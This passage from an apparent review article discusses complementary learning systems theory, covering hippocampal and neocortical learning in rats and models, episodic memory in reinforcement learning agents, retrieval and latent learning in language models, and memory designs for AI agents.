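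Singh and Schapiro judge the evidence for C-HORSE strongly favourable, although Schapiro led the model's development. They also list findings that it cannot yet explain. The hippocampus sometimes gives related items less similar codes than unrelated items, which C-HORSE does not do. In two studies, codes merged or moved apart in the same way throughout the hippocampus, with no difference between the routes. In a study of children and adults, the link between hippocampal size and statistical learning seemed to come from CA2, CA3 and a neighbouring region, with no sign of a contribution from CA1. But CA1 is a difficult place to test the theory because both routes end there. Silencing one of its incoming connections at a time is more informative than silencing the whole region.

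Singh and Schapiro object that combining memories at retrieval, as REMERGE does, is slow and takes a lot of computation, especially as the number of stored memories grows. This is plausible but hard to measure. REMERGE's units work in parallel, so a larger store need not mean a proportionally longer search, although more memories compete and longer chains need more rounds of processing. A direct route that stores the links in advance needs repeated, interleaved experience and may learn links that are never used. Singh and Schapiro think the hippocampus probably uses all three methods. C-HORSE can already imitate REMERGE through its route for episodes, but no existing model includes all three.

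### Six flavours and their places

The challenge to the idea that the neocortex learns slowly came from Richard Morris's laboratory in Edinburgh. Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and memory consolidation*, trained rats in an "event arena", a square enclosure 1.6 metres wide with six sand-filled wells. A rat tasted one of six flavours of food in a start box and then had to find more of it in the arena. Each flavour was always in its own well. Each session included one trial per flavour. The rats improved gradually and were reliably above chance from the tenth session. Rats without a hippocampus never learned the task.

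In session 21, the researchers replaced two of the pairs with new flavours in new wells. The rats had a single rewarded trial with each, and a day later they dug mostly in the right place. Forty-eight hours after the trial, the researchers removed about 90% of the hippocampus in ten of the rats and gave eight a sham operation. After recovery, the two groups remembered the new pairs equally well. However, the rats with hippocampal damage could not learn two further pairs, so learning still required the hippocampus despite the rats' existing knowledge.

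Several controls support this result. Performance fell to chance when the rats got no flavour in the start box, so they were not simply finding the food by smell. When the same rats moved to a different arena with new flavours, even those with an intact hippocampus learned about as slowly as they had the first time, so general experience with the task did not explain the fast learning either.

Another nine rats trained in two arenas over the same period. The pairs stayed the same in one arena and changed every two sessions in the other. The rats then had one trial with each of two new pairs in each arena, and a day later they remembered only the new pairs from the stable arena. Tse and colleagues take this as evidence that a schema, an organized body of knowledge, causes the fast learning. But the rats may also have learned that locations in the changing arena were not worth remembering.

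In a further group of rats, those that lost the hippocampus three hours after the trial performed at chance, while those that lost it after 48 hours remembered normally. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that even a few minutes with the hippocampus could allow many replays, so the neocortex may get many chances to learn from a single trial. The three-hour result suggests that a few minutes are not enough for a lasting memory, at least in rats that have had little chance to sleep.

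The neocortex starts to respond early. In *Schema dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex* (2011), the same laboratory measured the activity of genes associated with changes in synapses. Eighty minutes after rats encountered new pairs, this activity was higher in the neocortex if the arena was familiar. The increase was striking in the prelimbic area, part of the prefrontal cortex. Drugs acting there could prevent both new learning and the recall of older pairs. The gene activity indicates that synapses may be changing, but it doesn't show that the neocortex can already support the memory alone.

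A Yale laboratory has since found similarly fast learning in rats in an eight-armed maze (*Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*). The rats took six to eight weeks to learn six flavour-place pairs. New pairs then took 1.08 sessions on average, compared with 16.25 for the original ones. Some of this difference must arise because the rats had to work out general rules, such as not revisiting an arm, during their first training.

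Five rats learned new pairs just as fast when the researchers replaced all six at once, but they did badly when curtains hid the surrounding room. They therefore probably relied more on a map of the room and the rule that each flavour has a place than on the particular old pairs. In the ripple-disruption experiment described in the previous section, the rats had still learned the new pairs by the next day, after a night of undisturbed sleep. However, each new pair had three trials in its first session, and nobody removed the hippocampus afterwards. The study therefore replicates the fast learning but does not test whether the memories had become independent of the hippocampus.

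### Why consistent facts are easy to learn

McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information*, used the network from the 1995 penguin simulation, with the same settings, and taught it about a cardinal (a bird that flies) or a trout (a fish that swims). The network learned either one quickly, even without interleaving, and lost little of its older knowledge. The penguin again took many more presentations and interfered considerably with that knowledge. Although the learning rate was the same, the cardinal and the trout also produced larger changes in the critical connection weights, which parallels the gene activity in the rats.

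The network from the first section that multiplies an input of 1 by two weights can illustrate why. Call the weights u and v, their product a, and the target s. If each weight moves so as to reduce the squared error, then

τ du/dt = v(s − uv) and τ dv/dt = u(s − uv)

where τ sets the pace of learning. If the two weights are equal, their product follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Andrew Saxe and colleagues analysed deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. With suitable starting weights, a two-layer network of this kind learns each independent pattern in its data according to τ da/dt = 2a(s − a), where a is the pattern's current strength, s is its final strength and τ sets the timescale. If s is 1, reaching 0.9 takes about 3.4τ from a = 0.01 but only 1.1τ from a = 0.5. The head start saves less time in a network with a single weight, where τ da/dt = s − a and the corresponding times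 are 2.3τ and 1.6τ. With two layers, learning is slow at first because each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, and both start small.

When McClelland's network starts learning about the cardinal, the connections from its internal code for birds to "fly" and "wings" are already strong. The network mostly has to connect one new input to that code, and the strong later connections produce large corrections to the earlier ones. For the penguin, some corrections push its code towards the birds and others towards the fish, so the network must learn a new distinction. The equation only illustrates this, since it describes a single pattern in a linear network. McClelland also warns that his simulation does not model the rats' spatial task or the details of their brains.

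### The two amendments and their limits

Kumaran and colleagues use this work to amend the theory in two ways. The neocortex has to learn slowly to avoid catastrophic interference only when new information conflicts with existing knowledge, and its speed of learning is "prior-knowledge dependent, rather than being slow per se". They add that the hippocampus probably also learns faster with prior knowledge, because its input comes from the neocortex.

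It is less clear what counts as consistent. A rat can't work out where to find cinnamon from what it has learned about banana and bacon, so the new pairs were arbitrary in that sense, though consistent in another. McClelland notes a similar arbitrariness in his network, which has to assign each new input unit to a place among the concepts it has already learned. Unless researchers can measure consistency before they test the speed of learning, they could explain any fast result by calling the new material consistent and any slow one by calling it inconsistent. Kumaran and colleagues list the precise conditions for rapid consolidation as an open question.

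Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland are reluctant to apply the amendments to studies of sleep. After one night's sleep, people make more inferences that link separate memories, and newly learned words begin to compete with similar words they already know. Some researchers take such results as evidence of rapid transfer to the neocortex. But much of the material had no obvious fit with existing knowledge, so under the amended theory the transfer should have taken longer. Replay during sleep might instead have made the hippocampal memories stronger and quicker to retrieve, which could produce the same behaviour.

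Results from "fast mapping" would pose a larger problem for the theory if they held up. In this task, people see a familiar animal next to an unfamiliar one and answer a question such as whether the numbat's tail is pointing up, so they have to infer that "numbat" is the name of the unfamiliar animal. In two studies, patients with extensive hippocampal damage still remembered such names later, which suggests that the neocortex can learn an arbitrary fact quickly without the hippocampus. Kumaran and colleagues cite three later studies that failed to support this, one of them in healthy older adults. The rat results also count against it, since rats without a hippocampus could not learn new pairs even in a familiar arena.

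A later mathematical result limits the speed of consolidation for a different reason. Alemi, Aksay and Goldman (2025), in *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation*, consider an early weight w₁ and a late weight w₂ that together should reach a target w*. With a constant input of 1 and no noise, they change as

dw₁/dt = −η₁(w₁ + w₂ − w*) and dw₂/dt = η₂w₁

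Here η₁ and η₂ are the two learning rates. The early weight learns from the error, and the late weight learns only from the early one. Consolidation is complete when w₂ equals w* and w₁ has returned to zero. Alemi and colleagues prove that the system is sure to settle there if

η₂/η₁ ≤ 1 − μ

where μ is the largest disturbance in the error signal as a fraction of the error. If disturbances can reach a fifth of the error, the late stage may learn at most 80% as fast as the early one. Above the limit the system may still settle, but small disturbances can also grow into large swings. The model is based on the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and unlike the neocortex in CLS theory its late stage never learns from experience directly. Its limit is also relative, so it would allow a fast neocortex as long as the hippocampus is at least as fast. The rats are compatible with that, since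 they learned the new pairs in one trial but still needed the hippocampus three hours later.

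## What does a store of individual experiences add to an artificial agent?

The Deep Q-Network keeps its last million steps but uses them only for training. When it chooses a move, only the slow network computes the values. Blakeman and Mareschal (2020), in *A complementary learning systems approach to temporal difference learning*, object that such an agent has two stores but only one system that makes decisions. The animal at the watering hole can act on its memory of the lion at once, whereas the Deep Q-Network would have to train on that step until its weights had changed enough to affect its choice.

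Their remedy is a second, fast memory that takes part in the decision. It has only 36 units, each of which holds one situation and a value for every possible move there. In situation s, the agent finds the unit u that is closest to s and averages the two systems' values:

Q(s, a) = η · Q_fast(u, a) + (1 − η) · Q_slow(s, a)

The fast memory's value is given a weight, η, which is near 1 when the current situation closely matches a unit in that memory and near 0 when the match is poor. Suppose the slow network values a move at 0.5, but the fast memory holds a value of −1 from a bad experience in nearly the same place. If η is 0.8, the combined value is −0.7, and the agent will probably choose a different move. A single experience can move a value in the fast memory up to 90% of the way to its new target. A large prediction error in the slow network also pulls the nearest unit towards the current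 situation, so the units gather where the network predicts badly.

Blakeman and Mareschal tested the agent in grids of 100 squares with one reward and 20 penalties. It beat a Deep Q-Network with a buffer of 100,000 steps on most of 50 random grids. Switching off replay from the fast memory to the slow network made little difference, so the gain came mainly from consulting the fast memory when choosing actions. Performance fell much further when the units could no longer move to where the errors were. The Deep Q-Network did better on a grid where the agent only had to go straight up, and worse when penalties blocked the direct route. This fits the idea that the fast memory stores exceptions to what the slow network has generalized.

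These are small problems, however. Thirty-six units can cover more than a third of a 100-square world, but they couldn't cover that much of an Atari game. When the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, the Deep Q-Network learned faster than the agent with the fast memory, even though that memory had 225 units. The network's performance was less stable.

### Acting on the best memory

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, had already tried an agent that decides from stored experience alone. The team worked at DeepMind and included Hassabis, and their paper came out in June 2016, a month before the update of CLS theory. The agent plays a game to the end and then works backwards through it. For each situation s and move a, it calculates the return R, the total reward from that point on, and keeps the best return it has ever had:

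Q(s, a) ← max(Q(s, a), R)

If the agent has never tried a move in exactly this situation, it averages the stored returns for that move in the k most similar situations. With k = 3 and stored returns of 200, 300 and 400, the estimate would be 300. The Atari experiments used k = 11. The agent then makes the move with the highest value, except that about one move in every 200 is random.

On all five Atari games in the study, this agent learned faster at first than the Deep Q-Network, a version of that network with prioritized replay, and A3C, another leading deep learning method of the time. Once it had found a good sequence of moves by chance, it could repeat the sequence the next time it played. Atari games suit this approach because they contain no randomness after the start. Depending on the game, between 10% and 60% of the situations the agent met were exact repeats.

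Blundell and colleagues therefore also tested episodic control in a three-dimensional world where fewer than 0.1% of situations recurred exactly. In a level where the agent had to collect apples and avoid lemons, A3C needed over 40 million steps to match what episodic control achieved in under 3 million frames. In a maze with rare rewards, episodic control learned to score above zero on average after 20 to 30 million frames, and A3C never did.

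Slower methods eventually overtook the agent on two of the Atari games, Q*bert and River Raid, and on a simpler level that had only apples. Blundell and colleagues attribute the Atari results to game length. As the agent improved, each game lasted longer and brought relatively less new experience, while the networks could generalize more widely from the experience they had. CLS theory would predict a similar result for a hippocampus working alone.

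Keeping only the best return is a poor way to learn about danger. An animal that had once drunk safely at the watering hole would keep judging the place by its best visit, even if the lion later attacked it there. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is unsuitable where outcomes depend on chance, but storing the latest return instead worked less well in their early experiments. Blakeman and Mareschal add that the method needs tasks with a clear end, because it cannot compute a return until the task is over.

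### Looking things up

The 2016 paper compares the hippocampus with two other kinds of system, which look up stored items while they work on a problem. In the Neural Turing Machine, which Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2014, a neural network called the controller writes to and reads from a separate table of memory slots. To read by content, the controller produces a pattern, the key, and the system compares it with every slot. A common way to turn the similarities into weights is

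w_i = e^(β·s_i) / Σ_j e^(β·s_j)

Here s_i is the similarity between the key and slot i, and β sets how strongly the best match dominates. With similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and a β of 5, the weights are about 95%, 3% and 2%, so the result comes almost entirely from the best-matching slot. Because the weights vary smoothly, ordinary training can teach the controller what to store and what to retrieve.

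Kumaran and colleagues liken this lookup to pattern completion in the hippocampus, because a partial or noisy cue can retrieve a whole stored item. Others had compared the table to working memory, which holds information for the task at hand. The second comparison seems to fit the 2016 paper's example better, since the machine sees three random patterns and then has to recall the partner of one of them, all within 29 time steps.

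Memory networks, which Jason Weston and colleagues introduced in the same year, answer questions about a story by searching its sentences more than once. Suppose the story includes "Joe travelled to the office" and later "Joe left the milk", and the question is where the milk is. The system first retrieves the sentence about the milk, because it most closely resembles the question. It then combines that sentence with the question, searches earlier in the story for a match to both, and finds the sentence about Joe's journey, which gives the answer, the office. The second search looks only at earlier sentences because if Joe had gone on to the bathroom after leaving the milk, a search for any sentence about Joe could give the wrong room.

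Kumaran and colleagues see a parallel between memory networks and REMERGE, since both feed what they retrieve back in as a new cue. The comparison also extends to the neocortex, because a memory network must learn from a large body of text before it can measure how similar sentences are, though it stores the sentences themselves as separate records.

### Separate codes for separate tasks

CLS theory usually relies on replay to protect old skills during continual learning. Kumaran and colleagues' 2016 paper makes the less noticed argument that pattern separation could also help, especially before consolidation has had time to work. If the hippocampus gives each task its own code, learning a new task need not disturb the old ones.

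Their evidence comes from navigation, where each environment counts as a task. Rodents can keep reliable maps of more than ten environments at once, and Kumaran and colleagues cite a 2014 study with "eleven maps for eleven rooms" in its title. Each map seems to be a separate pattern of activity in CA3, with distinct codes for the places within it.

An artificial agent that copied this would have to recognize which task it was facing before it could choose the right code. It would also gain nothing from what the tasks had in common, which is the usual drawback of pattern separation. Blakeman and Mareschal's agent offers only indirect support. It adapted better than the Deep Q-Network when they added an obstacle to a grid it had already learned, but they did not return it to the original grid to see what it had forgotten.

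### What language models cannot do with what they have learned

A language model learns parametrically, by adjusting its weights to predict the next word or piece of a word in its training text. It can also use the text it is currently reading, called its context, without changing its weights. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, including McClelland, argue in *Latent learning* (2025) that models use facts much more flexibly when those facts are in their context.

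Their example is a model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". It can usually answer "Who did Plato teach?" but generally not "Who taught Aristotle?". It can answer both when the sentence is in its context. The model has therefore learned the fact and can reverse facts given in its context, but it generally cannot reverse this one from its weights alone.

The researchers connect this failure to latent learning, the ability to pick up information that is useless now but may help with a later task. In classic experiments, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze. When they later became hungry or thirsty, they ran to the right place. Damage to the hippocampal region impairs latent learning in some experiments but not in others.

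Lampinen and colleagues trained models from scratch on invented material. In the reversal test, the models learned 20,000 facts about made-up entities and the reverse of all but 200 of them, then had to supply the missing 200. In the codebook test, they learned 4,096 codes, each translating 40 symbols into others. For some codes, the translation exercises left out certain symbols that appeared in the definition, and the test used only those symbols. The models could recite the definitions and translate the symbols when the definition was included in the input. Without it, they scored close to zero, as they did on the missing reversals.

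The researchers then gave the models an episodic memory. Before each question, they placed at least one relevant training document in the context, along with some irrelevant ones. Models trained and tested this way did very well on both tests. Neither extra training data in each step nor retrieving only irrelevant documents produced the same gain.

The models also had to learn how to use what they retrieved. One in eight reversal examples showed a fact and its reverse together, and many codebook examples gave a definition followed by a translation. When the researchers removed these examples, accuracy with retrieval fell to about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks.

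The maze test is closest to the rat experiments. Each maze contained 20 objects. In training, 15 served as goals and the agent only passed the other 5. Retrieval made the agent significantly better at finding those 5, but the agent still did much worse on them than on familiar goals. In a test with more natural text, models without retrieval could often guess the answer from loose associations, for instance that eagles have wings because birds do. Retrieval helped more clearly, though still modestly, when there were fewer such clues.

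Some earlier studies found that models can combine facts from separate training documents. In one, a model learned that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent's AI, the model could answer in German. Lampinen and colleagues reply that associations alone may produce this result, and that success rates in such studies are usually low.

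The main limit of their study is that the researchers supplied the relevant episode, so the models never had to find it. A search for similar words would probably find "Plato taught Aristotle" from the question "Who taught Aristotle?", since both mention Aristotle. It is harder to know that an agent looking for a red sphere would benefit from an old walk to a blue pyramid that happened to pass the sphere. In one version of the maze test, the researchers had to choose walks from the same maze that included the object and began at or near the agent's starting point. Researchers could instead train the model in advance on reversed facts and other implications, but they would have to guess which ones it will need.

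### The brain as a retrieval system

Many language model applications already use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store for relevant text and adds it to the model's context. Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, propose that the brain does something similar. In their model, a language model represents the neocortex and a separate associative memory represents the hippocampus. The associative memory weights its records using the formula above, with β set high so that one record gets nearly all the weight.

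Unlike ordinary retrieval systems, the model compresses what it stores. It reduces each event to a gist, a list of numbers that takes up no more context than one piece of a word, and stores this with the details that are hardest to predict from the gist. The language model reconstructs the event from the gist and these details. In one story, Jane oversleeps and arrives late on her first day at work. From the gist alone, the model recalled this correctly but added that she got lost on the way to the office. People's memories also shift towards what they expect. Replay then trains the language model on its own reconstructions until it can roughly reproduce the event without the store.

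Spens and Burgess also tested whether their model could infer from the memories "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef" and "ef WEST gh" that ab lies north of gh. Retrieving two memories and passing them to the trained network worked better than using either system alone. This is unsurprising. The place names were random, so the network could not have inferred the answer without the memories, and the store alone could only return a random place from the memories it retrieved. The result still shows how the two systems could divide the work.

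The simulations also reproduced the problem that CLS theory began with. As the language model trained on new stories without replaying the old ones, it forgot them faster than people would. Spens and Burgess suggest that the brain protects its long-term knowledge in ways that language models do not.

### Memory for agents in 2026

Most work on memory for language model agents leaves the model's weights fixed and puts everything new in the context or an external store. In CLS terms, such agents have a hippocampus but no consolidation. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that agents need both. Long contexts take a lot of computation, and models reason less well as the context grows. A fixed model also cannot adapt when its world changes fundamentally, while constantly changing the weights brings back catastrophic interference. They propose a long-term store for immediate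 use and occasional training sessions that transfer what is useful into the weights. As a position paper, it does not test this design.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) disputes the need to keep changing the weights, arguing that an agent could improve by revising its store and learning better rules for managing it. But the paper calls it an open question whether memory can drive genuine continual learning. Many benchmarks test only whether an agent can recall its history, and irrelevant or conflicting memories can make its actions worse. As the store grows, an old record may also remain there but rank too low in searches for the agent to find it.

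The paper proposes comparing an agent that has kept its memory with an identical agent whose memory has been reset. The difference in their performance would measure what the memory contributes. To locate failures, the paper separates four stages. The store must preserve the information, and the agent must find it, use it, and do better as a result. If each stage succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, the memory would help only about 66% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments largely removed the need to find the information by supplying the right episode.

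### When stored codes go stale

Consolidation also creates what Kumaran and colleagues call the "index maintenance" problem. As the neocortex learns, its codes change, and the hippocampus's old records may no longer match them. The 1995 paper suggested that this happens to memories from early childhood.

For example, suppose a network represents milk as (1, 0) and bread as (0, 1), and a store keeps both codes. Further training then rotates all the network's codes by 60 degrees, so that milk becomes (0.5, 0.87). The new code for milk has a similarity of 0.5 to the stored code for milk and 0.87 to the stored code for bread. A search for milk now returns bread, although nothing in the store has changed.

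Blundell and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing their agent's codes before it began to learn, which kept the codes readable but meant they couldn't improve with experience. In one version, a network trained on a million frames of random play produced the codes. This version did noticeably worse on the game Frostbite, perhaps because random play rarely reaches the later stages.

Lampinen and colleagues encountered this problem in the reinforcement learning version of their maze test, where the agent retrieved internal states saved when the episode first happened. They expect that later changes to the agent's weights made these states somewhat harder to use, but retrieval still helped. Their text tests avoided the problem because the current model reread the retrieved documents, so its codes were always up to date. Dorovatas and colleagues note that, for agents in general, raw text works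 with any model but takes up more space, while saved internal states are compact but usually tied to the model that produced them.

The brain cannot use raw text as a backup, because whatever reaches the hippocampus has already passed through the neocortex. Spens and Burgess suggest that one cause of forgetting could be that stored gists no longer match the neocortex's current code. Replay might prevent this by letting the hippocampus store old events again in that code. The 2016 paper cites a 2004 model by Szabolcs Káli and Peter Dayan in which offline replay maintains such memories, but leaves open whether and how the hippocampus updates its records.
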